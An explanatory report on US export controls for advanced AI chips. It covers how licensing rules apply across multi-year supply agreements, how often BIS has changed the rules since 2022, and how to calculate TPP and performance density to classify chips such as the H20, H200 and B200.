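# Export controls on advanced AI chips: keeping compliance current through multi-year supply agreements

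## What the chip controls are and why long supply agreements strain them

Export controls on advanced AI chips require companies to get government permission before sending certain processors, or computers that contain them, to certain countries or customers, or for certain uses. Data centers use these processors to train and run large AI models. The US rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. Its first broad controls on advanced chips and the computers built around them date from October 2022, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The latest major change, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access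 to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or the remote access rule, took effect on November 19, 2026.

The controls' stated purpose is national security. When BIS announced an earlier revision, it said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage." According to the remote access rule, AI models trained on such chips could help an adversary develop weapons, run cyberattacks and spread disinformation. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" because Executive Order 14434 changed the government's term. "SI semiconductors" are the same AI chips as before.

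The controls apply each time a chip moves to another country and, in many cases, when its owner or use changes. Companies buy chips and build data centers under agreements that run for years, so a delivery that needed no license when the parties signed may need one by the time it ships.

### Exports, reexports and in-country transfers

*15 C.F.R. § 734.13* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner." The definition also covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which matters more to chip designers with foreign engineers than to a company that ships servers.

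A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to US rules from one foreign country to another. Stops along the way do not change the destination. Under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, shipping servers from Taiwan through Singapore to China counts as a reexport to China.

US jurisdiction continues after delivery and covers in-country transfers. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, even if the item doesn't move. For example, a data center in Japan makes a transfer when it sells its servers to another Japanese company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that under the remote access rule, a new use of the same servers by the same owner can also require a license. This holds even if whoever now has the servers took no part in the original sale.

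### How US rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

BIS has authority only over items that are "subject to the EAR." US-origin goods qualify wherever they are. But most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States.

The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by extending US controls to items made abroad with US technology or equipment. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an advanced chip can qualify in either of two ways. It may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as design software. Or it may come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, which can include testing equipment, is the direct product of such technology or software. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that a product with no US content that never enters the United States can therefore still fall under US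 control. Since advanced chip factories depend on American tools and design software, in practice the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip made in Taiwan.

The rule now applies worldwide, though an earlier version also depended on the chip's destination. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote access rule kept the worldwide scope but removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 licensing framework that BIS never enforced.

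Many foreign-made goods fall outside the EAR if their controlled US content stays below a set share of their value, called the de minimis level. For these chips, however, National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign-made chip subject to the EAR remains so after a manufacturer puts it into a foreign-made board or server.

None of this means that every shipment needs a license. It means only that someone has to work out whether it does.

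### The four questions behind a license decision

A license is BIS's permission for a specific export, reexport or transfer that the rules otherwise forbid. BIS's *Commerce Control List Classification* lists four facts that determine whether a seller needs one: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. According to the same page, most US commercial exports need no license. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* adds a fifth fact, which matters less for chip sales than the other four: what else the parties do. A seller may be barred from other dealings with someone who finances or ships goods for a weapons program.

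The rules identify an item by its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code on BIS's Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090, largely because of their computing power, which the rules measure as total processing performance (TPP). Sellers may classify their own products or ask BIS to do it. A seller who uses the wrong code still needs any license the correct code requires.

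The controls depend partly on a chip's country of ultimate destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important one here is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists its members as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose, and the chip rules usually name Macau alongside the group.

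Whether an export needs a license depends partly on whether the recipient is on a government list. The best-known list is the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a license that BIS usually refuses. An unlisted customer can also trigger a license requirement through its ownership. In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a license when the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the customer operates. A server sold to the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore needs a license, even if a German company in the same city could buy it without one. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the guidance to confusion over the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS said in 2025 that it would not enforce that rule,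 some companies wondered whether the older ownership control had lapsed too, but it was still in force.

End-use controls once mostly concerned military and supercomputer uses. Chinese companies could meanwhile rent computing power in data centers outside China, including in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. The remote access rule now treats renting large amounts of computing power to a company whose parent is in a D:5 country or Macau as an end use that needs a license. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips according to a TechCrunch calculation cited by The Vanguard USA.

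If the answers mean a license is required, the seller checks whether a license exception (a standing authorization with conditions) applies, and applies for a license if none does. Each of the four answers can change independently during a three-year agreement. BIS can rewrite an ECCN or extend controls to another country, a Chinese group can buy the customer, and a data center can take on a new tenant.

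### What it means to "know"

Several of these controls apply only when the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use. BIS's definition of the word in the EAR is broader than its ordinary meaning. It covers positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, and also awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur. BIS can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning them, for example by deliberately not asking about a suspicious customer.

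In July 2025 a seller of chip-design software pleaded guilty and agreed to a $140 million resolution with the Justice Department and BIS over exports to China. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) reports that the BIS settlement was based on what the company had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, and calls this an escalation in how BIS uses its definition of knowledge.

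The definition of knowledge covers future events, which matters for long agreements. If a seller learns in the first year that a customer will probably resell its servers to a forbidden buyer in the second, the seller already has knowledge. The EAR also forbid anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A seller who learns that a customer diverted the first batch of servers must stop servicing that batch, and would struggle to claim ignorance about the next one.

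For data centers, the remote access rule goes further by requiring exporters to obtain information about the data center's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau own or control any of its customers. Lawyers differ on what happens if the data center cannot or will not answer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the rule as presuming that the exporter has knowledge, whereas National Law Review describes a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding. On either reading, the exporter should not move the chips until it has the answers.

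### From designer to tenant

Whoever exports, reexports or transfers an AI chip is legally responsible for complying with the controls. A single chip passes through many companies, so it can require several license decisions, each made by a company with only some of the relevant information.

The supply chain starts with a designer, such as Nvidia, which usually has another company make the chip. The designer knows the chip's performance best, and companies further down the chain tend to rely on its classification, although each remains responsible for classifying the chip correctly.

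A foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, then manufactures the chip, and an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company packages and tests it. Neither can easily tell what a customer will do with a design. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore set procedures for both, under which certain advanced logic chips are presumed to be controlled data center chips unless the company can show otherwise. The remote access rule left fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the countries that concern BIS. Foundries and packagers now need to check where every design customer and its ultimate parent are located. The new rule also affects designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight point out that those headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under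 it, and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

Next a server maker mounts the chips on boards and builds them into computers, often in yet another country. It has to classify the finished machine, and shipping that machine across a border is a separate export or reexport. Some servers go straight to the customer, and others go through a distributor. A distributor that resells them has to answer the same four questions as the original seller, and it may be the only party in the chain that has dealt with the final buyer.

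The data center operator installs the servers. Until recently its main concern was whether it could lawfully receive them. Now it must also keep track of who its customers are and who owns them, because exporters will ask. If chips already in its data centers begin to supply computing power above the threshold to companies with a D:5 or Macau parent, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or another party, must get BIS's authorization.

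The last party in the chain is the tenant, often an AI developer, which rents computing power and never takes delivery of a chip. The remote access rule does not require the tenant to get a license merely to rent. But whether the operator and the exporter need one can depend on who owns the tenant and what business it does. Holland & Knight note that, according to BIS, the control also covers a tenant from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a D:5 company. The exporter is thus responsible for facts about a company that is several contracts removed from it and that it may never have dealt with.

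### Why companies commit for years

Supply agreements run for years mainly because supply is scarce. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that demand for the company's products still exceeded supply. Nvidia orders memory, packaging and factory capacity far ahead to secure them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments at $390 billion on October 25, 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear agreements for memory.

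Of the $390 billion, Nvidia expects to fulfill $69 billion by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year, $92 billion in the year after that and $26 billion later. More than four-fifths of the total falls after January 2027, under export rules that are not yet known. These are Nvidia's purchases from its suppliers, not its sales to customers, but a company with that much capacity on order has a strong reason to want its customers to commit early too.

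The parties also have other financial ties. Kress indicated that Nvidia might give suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand their factories. Orders can also fix prices. Nvidia is absorbing higher component costs to honor purchase orders it has already accepted, and expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% as a result. Data centers lengthen the timescale further because someone has to finance and build them long before they earn anything. Nvidia has provided $105 billion in credit support for one campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. Chips that stay in Ohio need no export license, but an operator abroad that borrows to build on similar terms takes on the same kind of fixed cost and also risks not receiving its chips.

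Suppose that a Malaysian-owned operator ordered servers in early 2026, for delivery every quarter until the end of 2028. At the time, exports of such chips to Malaysia generally didn't need a license. On November 16, 2026, BIS released the remote access rule, which extended the license requirement to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for customers with a US parent. The rule took effect three days later. Shipments already on their way could finish under the old rule if they met certain conditions and arrived within 30 days. Every later delivery needs a license regardless of the contract date, and BIS may refuse it. Meanwhile, the operator still has to pay for its building, and the seller still has its own orders with suppliers.

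In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government began requiring an export license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The charge covered unsold stock and components Nvidia had committed to buy for a chip it could no longer ship freely.

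## How often the rules change and how much notice companies get

The H20 order was one of 12 main changes to the US chip controls between October 2022 and November 2026, nine of them since the start of 2025. In the table, notice is the time from the day BIS released the text (or, for the H20, told Nvidia) to the day the change took effect.

| Change | Text released | In force | Days of notice | Transition or end date |
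|---|---|---|---|---|
| First broad chip controls | October 7, 2022 | October 7 to 21, 2022, in stages | 0 to 14 | Staged start |
| Revised chip limits, more countries | October 17, 2023 | November 17, 2023 | 31 | The month before the start |
| Controls on memory and chipmaking tools | December 2, 2024 | December 2, 2024 | 0 | Many duties began on December 31, 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 13, 2025 | January 13, 2025 | 0 | Most duties due to begin on May 15, 2025 |
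| License requirement for Nvidia's H20 | April 9, 2025, to Nvidia | April 9, 2025 | 0 | None |
| Decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | May 2025 | May 2025 | 0 | Formal rescission on November 19, 2026 |
| Affiliates Rule | September 29, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | 0 | Stayed after six weeks |
| First stay of the Affiliates Rule | November 10, 2025 | November 10, 2025 | 0 | Ended November 9, 2026 |
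| H200 licensing policy | January 15, 2026, after a White House decision in December | January 15, 2026 | 0 from publication | None |
| Guidance on subsidiaries of Chinese companies | May 31, 2026 | Already in force, according to BIS | 0 | None |
| Second stay of the Affiliates Rule | November 5, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 4 | Ends January 10, 2027 |
| Remote access rule | November 15, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | 4 | 30 days for shipments under way, 90 days for existing data center services |

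Only the October 2023 rule gave companies a full month before it took effect. Two others took effect immediately but gave companies longer to comply. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on December 2, 2024, the day BIS released it. Exporters had to watch for eight new red flags from that day, but had until December 31 to comply with many of the other changes, including new controls on high-bandwidth memory. A compliance calendar therefore needs the effective date, the compliance date and the deadline in any savings clause, which lets shipments already under way finish under the old rule.

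### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies the longest preparation time of any of these changes, but BIS never enforced it. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a worldwide license requirement for leading AI chips, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany. The rule capped most other countries at 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s.

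Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the rule, and shipments under way on that date had until June 14 to finish. But in May BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule's text stayed in the EAR for another 18 months, and confusion over which older controls still applied led BIS to issue guidance in May 2026.

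### Why BIS can act without warning

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most US agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments on it, and then wait 30 days before the final version takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives BIS most of its powers, exempts the agency from all of these steps.

The Commerce Department can skip public comment more easily for export controls than for ordinary rules, as a single page of the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, shows. On January 15, 2026, the department deleted some obsolete rules about using official mail to help find missing children. To skip public comment, it had to argue that it had "good cause." Its new policy on licensing H200 chips for China, which took effect the same day, begins lower on that page. For that policy, the department skipped public comment by citing the Export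 Control Reform Act (ECRA), without having to argue good cause.

The main practical argument for the exemption is that buyers who hear in January of a ban due in June can stockpile before it starts. The drawback is that companies point out mistakes only after a rule binds them, and BIS can be slow to respond. In December 2024, BIS added new rules to those it had issued in October 2023 while it was still working through comments on the earlier ones. Comments on the remote access rule are due by January 19, 2027, two months after it took effect.

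### How companies find out

BIS makes most large changes through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. The text usually appears on the Federal Register's website shortly before official publication. The announcement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) came out on a Sunday. BIS filed the rule on Monday, and it took effect on Thursday. According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. This is a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies trying to predict the next rule therefore need to follow other agencies as well as the Commerce Department.

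A seller has to check its customers' names again after each addition to the Entity List, because an addition doesn't change the status of a chip or a country. Kelley Drye reports that BIS announced 140 additions on December 2, 2024, the same day as its new rules on memory and chipmaking tools.

A stay suspends a rule without repealing it, and the rule returns on a set date unless BIS acts again. The Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own, was in force for six weeks before BIS stayed it for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) added two months to the stay. BIS filed it on November 5, 2026, four days before the first stay ran out. Until that filing, sellers had to be ready to apply the rule from November 9. They now face the same uncertainty because the rule may return on January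 10, 2027.

Guidance comes with no notice, because BIS presents it as an explanation of what the rules already meant. This was true of the May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries and of parts of the remote access rule's introduction. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to the EAR. According to WilmerHale, BIS now says an older license requirement already applied to some exports to data centers where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. BIS adds that companies that violated the requirement should disclose this voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "significant but contestable." If BIS is right, some companies broke the rules well before it published this interpretation.

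The hardest change for outsiders to anticipate is an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells a company, without publishing a rule, that it needs a license for a particular item, destination or customer. The company's customers and competitors may learn of the letter only if the company tells them. The remote access rule gives BIS a similar power, which it can use by notifying companies individually or by amending the EAR.

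Some companies also hear about changes early through private contacts. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* cites a House committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, a senior Nvidia lawyer. According to the summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales to China in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for feedback, and passed their position on to US officials. A small distributor would be unlikely to get such a preview, though it isn't clear whether the department adopted any of the companies' suggestions.

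### The H20 order and what it cost

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with limits that BIS had already published, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025). But on April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the chip to China. Nvidia disclosed an expected $5.5 billion charge on April 15. Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports that the H20's high-speed connections had raised concerns about its use in supercomputers, and that the restrictions also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. AMD estimated that its charges could reach about $800 million.

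Nvidia first expected a $5.5 billion charge, but the final figure was $4.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement began and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Converge Digest reports that the company expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales the following quarter. The charge is a cost, while the $2.5 billion and the $8 billion are revenue that Nvidia had hoped to earn, so adding all three would overstate the loss.

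The government began issuing licenses for the H20 in July 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported in August that a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had received them. But Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to China-based customers for the quarter that ended on July 27. It sold some of its H20 stock elsewhere, which let it recover $180 million it had set aside for losses.

In December 2025, the government approved sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20 it had blocked in April. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies by the end of May 2026. By November 2026, however, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licenses. Suppliers that cut production after the April order would have been short of chips when the government allowed sales again, and any that expanded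 production for the H200 would have lost that market within a year.

### A three-year agreement signed in January 2024

Suppose that a US server maker agreed in January 2024 to deliver AI servers to a data center in Singapore every quarter through December 2026. A Singaporean company owns the data center and rents part of it to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company. The October 2023 rule was already in force, and deliveries to this customer generally needed no license. These later changes would have affected the agreement:

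- April 2024: BIS corrected and clarified its October 2023 rules. The seller had to check that its classification was still right.
- December 2024: BIS introduced the eight new red flags and added 140 names to the Entity List. The seller had to screen everyone in the deal again.
- January 13, 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Singapore was not one of the 18 partners, so from May 15 the seller would need a license or would have to keep within an exception. One exception allowed each customer about 1,700 H100s a year.
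- January 16, 2025: BIS published its due diligence rule for foundries and packaging companies. The seller had to ask whether the new checks would delay its supply of chips.
- May 2025: BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, and the seller's preparations for it came to nothing.
- September 2025: The Affiliates Rule took effect. The seller had to find out whether listed parties owned the operator.
- November 2025: BIS stayed the Affiliates Rule for a year.
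- May 2026: BIS issued its guidance on subsidiaries. The seller had to confirm where the operator's ultimate parent had its headquarters.
- November 9, 2026: BIS extended the stay to January 10, 2027.
- November 19, 2026: The remote access rule took effect. The seller needed a license for Singapore and had to find out how much computing power the Chinese tenant rented.

Most of these changes would have required extra work from the seller, but only the last would have stopped a shipment to this customer. If the checks found nothing wrong, eleven of the twelve deliveries could have gone ahead without a license. The twelfth, due in December 2026, needs one unless it was already on its way on November 19 and arrives within 30 days.

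The operator may still need a license for the servers from the first eleven deliveries. If the Chinese tenant was already renting more than the threshold, the operator has until about February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue the rental. By then the supply agreement will have ended. The H20 order and the H200 policy would not have affected the agreement, because they concerned sales to China.

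### Three bills in the annual defense bill

Companies usually get much more warning of changes made by Congress. Lawmakers often attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that has passed every year for half a century. ECRA became law as part of the bill for fiscal 2019.

Three more measures may follow. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip sales to China, the Chip Security Act would require location or inventory checks on exported chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking tools. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add all three to the defense bill.

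The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, so Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compare the House bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the Senate version contains all three measures.

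On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include the measures in the final bill. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that he was the last lawmaker who needed to approve them, and that the measures had changed little during negotiations. By December 5, Congress had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

The measures will probably become law. President Trump has not endorsed them, but the White House added language to the AI Overwatch Act about Chinese access to overseas data centers. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65% that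 at least a couple of the measures would pass. That estimate now looks low because Marketplace published it before news of Scott's approval.

Other disputes could still delay the defense bill. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that twelve senators want to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, lawmakers will have to reintroduce the measures.

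If either bill passes, sellers still will not know all their new duties right away. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to write a requirement, and the MATCH Act would begin with negotiations with allies. Both would lead to further rules with their own dates.

### Whether unstable rules drive buyers away

Critics of the controls argue that uncertainty makes American chips a worse long-term purchase. Former congressman Todd Tiahrt warns in Townhall that the three bills would add to this uncertainty and that customers may bypass American suppliers. He compares the bills to a 1998 law, which he voted for, that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Tiahrt also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a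 year earlier.

Tiahrt's examples are better evidence against strict rules than against unstable ones. The satellite restrictions stayed in place for nearly 15 years, so foreign manufacturers were responding to a rule that hardly changed. Huawei grew in China, where US rules keep out the most advanced American chips. Tiahrt names no buyers outside China who chose other chips because they could not rely on US deliveries, which would be stronger evidence. Nvidia still cannot meet demand, which suggests that few buyers have left so far. But buyers who have committed for years cannot switch quickly, so any loss of trust might not yet show in sales.

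Defenders of frequent rule changes usually argue that companies find ways around fixed rules. Nvidia built the H20 to fit the published limits, and Chinese companies that could not buy chips rented them abroad. BIS had to revise its first chip limits after only a year, and it added measures against circumvention at the same time. In 2024, it acknowledged that controls designed to spare ordinary trade are more complex than broad ones. A broader control might need fewer revisions, but it would block more harmless sales.

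However, this reply justifies only some of the changes since 2022, including the October 2023 rule, the H20 order and the remote access rule. It doesn't explain why BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, stayed the Affiliates Rule twice, or approved the H200 after blocking a weaker chip. Those were policy reversals that a company could not have predicted by studying how buyers evade the rules.

The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* suggests that putting controls into statute would stop future presidents from trading them away. Doing so would also make mistakes harder to correct. The Defense and State Departments eventually concluded that the satellite restrictions were harming American industry and national security, but could not lift them without another act of Congress.

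## Classifying a chip and keeping the classification current

Classifying an AI chip is mostly arithmetic. The figures usually come from the manufacturer's data sheet and the calculation takes a few minutes, but a seller who uses the wrong line can easily get a result that is double or half the correct one.

### The two measures

AI chips spend most of their time on one operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. BIS builds its definition of total processing performance on that "multiply-accumulate" operation:

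TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Bit length is the number of bits in the longest input to the multiplication. The formula includes the 2 because the industry conventionally counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Data sheets generally count this way already, so a seller can multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. In BIS's own example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

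Performance density is TPP divided by "applicable die area." A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished chip may contain several. The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimeters, of all logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories now use.

3A090.a covers the more powerful chips, and 3A090.b covers a band below them. BIS set the current thresholds in October 2023, and Morrison Foerster lists no new thresholds among the changes in the remote access rule. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers fall outside both paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800. At or above 4,800 they stay in 3A090, though a license exception may apply, so a powerful gaming card can be controlled. 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

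For sales to China and Macau, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips at or below the level of Nvidia's H200. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads and writes memory, under 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). These limits don't change a chip's classification, so the H200 is still a 3A090.a chip and still needs a license for China.

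### Four chips worked through

The table applies these measures to the manufacturers' published specifications.

| Chip or limit | Speed at 8 bits, trillions of operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Not needed | 4,800 | 3A090.a, under the January 2026 line |
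| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | Not needed | 6,000 | 3A090.a, just under the line |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | Not needed | About 8,000 | 3A090.a, over the line |
| *3A090.a, first test* | | 4,800 or more | Any | | |
| *3A090.a, second test* | | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | | |
| *3A090.b, first test* | | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | | |
| *3A090.b, second test* | | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | | |
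| *January 2026 line* | | Below 21,000 | | Below 6,500 | |

Density matters only for the H20, because a data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a whatever its size. Nvidia gives the H100's die area as 814 square millimeters, and the H20 is generally understood to use the same die. On that basis, the H20's density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. The H20 falls 32 TPP points short of the first test in 3A090.b, and its density is below the 3.2 required by the second. The published thresholds therefore did not cover the H20, so the government had to act by notifying Nvidia directly.

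The MI325X is only 81 points below the January 2026 threshold, so a version that AMD advertised as half a percent faster would exceed it.

### Common mistakes

**Counting sparse operations.** Some chips can skip zeros in a calculation, which doubles their advertised speed. Nvidia's H200 data sheet gives 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, with a note that the figure assumes this "sparsity." BIS counts only dense operations, which don't skip zeros. A seller who used the headline figure would get a TPP of 31,664 and wrongly conclude that the H200 was over the January 2026 line. The same error would put the H20 in 3A090.b.

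A seller can miscalculate TPP by using the wrong bit length. The speed and the bit length must come from the same line of the data sheet. Multiplying a 16-bit speed of 300 by 8, for example, gives 2,400 instead of 4,800. Many chips multiply short numbers but add the results in a longer format, and only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication counts. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the seller has to calculate TPP for each and use the highest. A chip that ran three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 would have a higher TPP at 4 bits.

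A seller can misclassify a chip with several dies by miscalculating its TPP or its density. TPP is the total for every processing unit in the chip. The B200 contains two large dies, each with a TPP of about 18,000, so a seller who classified them separately would put both under the January 2026 threshold. Including memory in the area makes the density too low. A data center chip with a TPP of 1,800 and 500 square millimeters of logic has a density of 3.6, which puts it in 3A090.b. Counting another 200 square millimeters of memory would lower the figure to 2.6 and make the chip look uncontrolled.

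**Overlooking boards and servers.** A computer that contains a 3A090.a or 3A090.b chip falls under 4A090 or under a code ending in ".z." BIS added the .z codes in 2023 for items that already had another classification, such as servers with encryption functions, which can fall under 5A002.z or 5A992.z. A sales system that searches only for 3A090 will miss them. The opposite mistake is to add up the chips in a server. Eight H20s have a combined TPP of 18,944, but the server's classification depends on whether any one chip meets the limits. (Aggregate TPP, which does add chips together, is a separate test for data centers.)

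A correct classification can also become outdated even if the chip doesn't change. BIS assumes that a chip's speed is the highest value its manufacturer claims in published material, so a new brochure can raise the TPP. A new campaign marketing the chip for data centers can bring it under the entry when it was previously outside. The seller should keep the version of the data sheet it used, the calculation, and the dated text of the rule, and check all three before each delivery.

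### Why the measures keep changing

In October 2022, BIS controlled chips that combined a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more with an interconnect speed of at least 600 GB/s. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded with the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same TPP as the controlled A100 (4,992), but an interconnect speed of 400 GB/s instead of 600.

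BIS concluded that some chips the controls didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as chips they did. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore replaced the old tests with the current 3A090.a and 3A090.b. These have no interconnect test, so the A800 was controlled on its TPP alone. The performance density test was meant to stop a different workaround, combining many small chips that each fall below the main TPP threshold.

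TPP and density leave out memory bandwidth, as the H20 then showed. When a chip runs a finished model, its speed often depends less on arithmetic than on how quickly it can read the model from memory. The H20 has 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth. Nvidia said in an April 2025 disclosure that the new license requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nine months later, BIS added a memory bandwidth figure to its published policy for China.

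In both cases, Nvidia reduced the capabilities that BIS measured but kept much of the rest, and BIS or another part of the government later restricted the chip. The H20 was on sale for little more than a year before it needed a license. A chip designed to sit just below a threshold is therefore a risk for a seller planning several years of deliveries, even if its present classification is correct.

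### Promising chips that nobody has designed yet

Long agreements often promise "successor products" so that the buyer isn't left with old chips in the third year. The seller can't classify a successor until the chip's specifications exist, and manufacturers usually want each generation to be much faster than the last.

A seller that has promised a Chinese customer "H200 or successor products", for example, would struggle to supply a successor. To stay within the January 2026 policy's limits, the successor could have at most about 33% more TPP than the H200 and 35% more memory bandwidth. The B200 has more than twice the TPP. The policy also covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it, so a chip launched in 2027 would fall outside the policy even if it met both limits. A seller that promises a chip "at least as good" as the H200 therefore has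 few products it could hope to deliver, and perhaps none.

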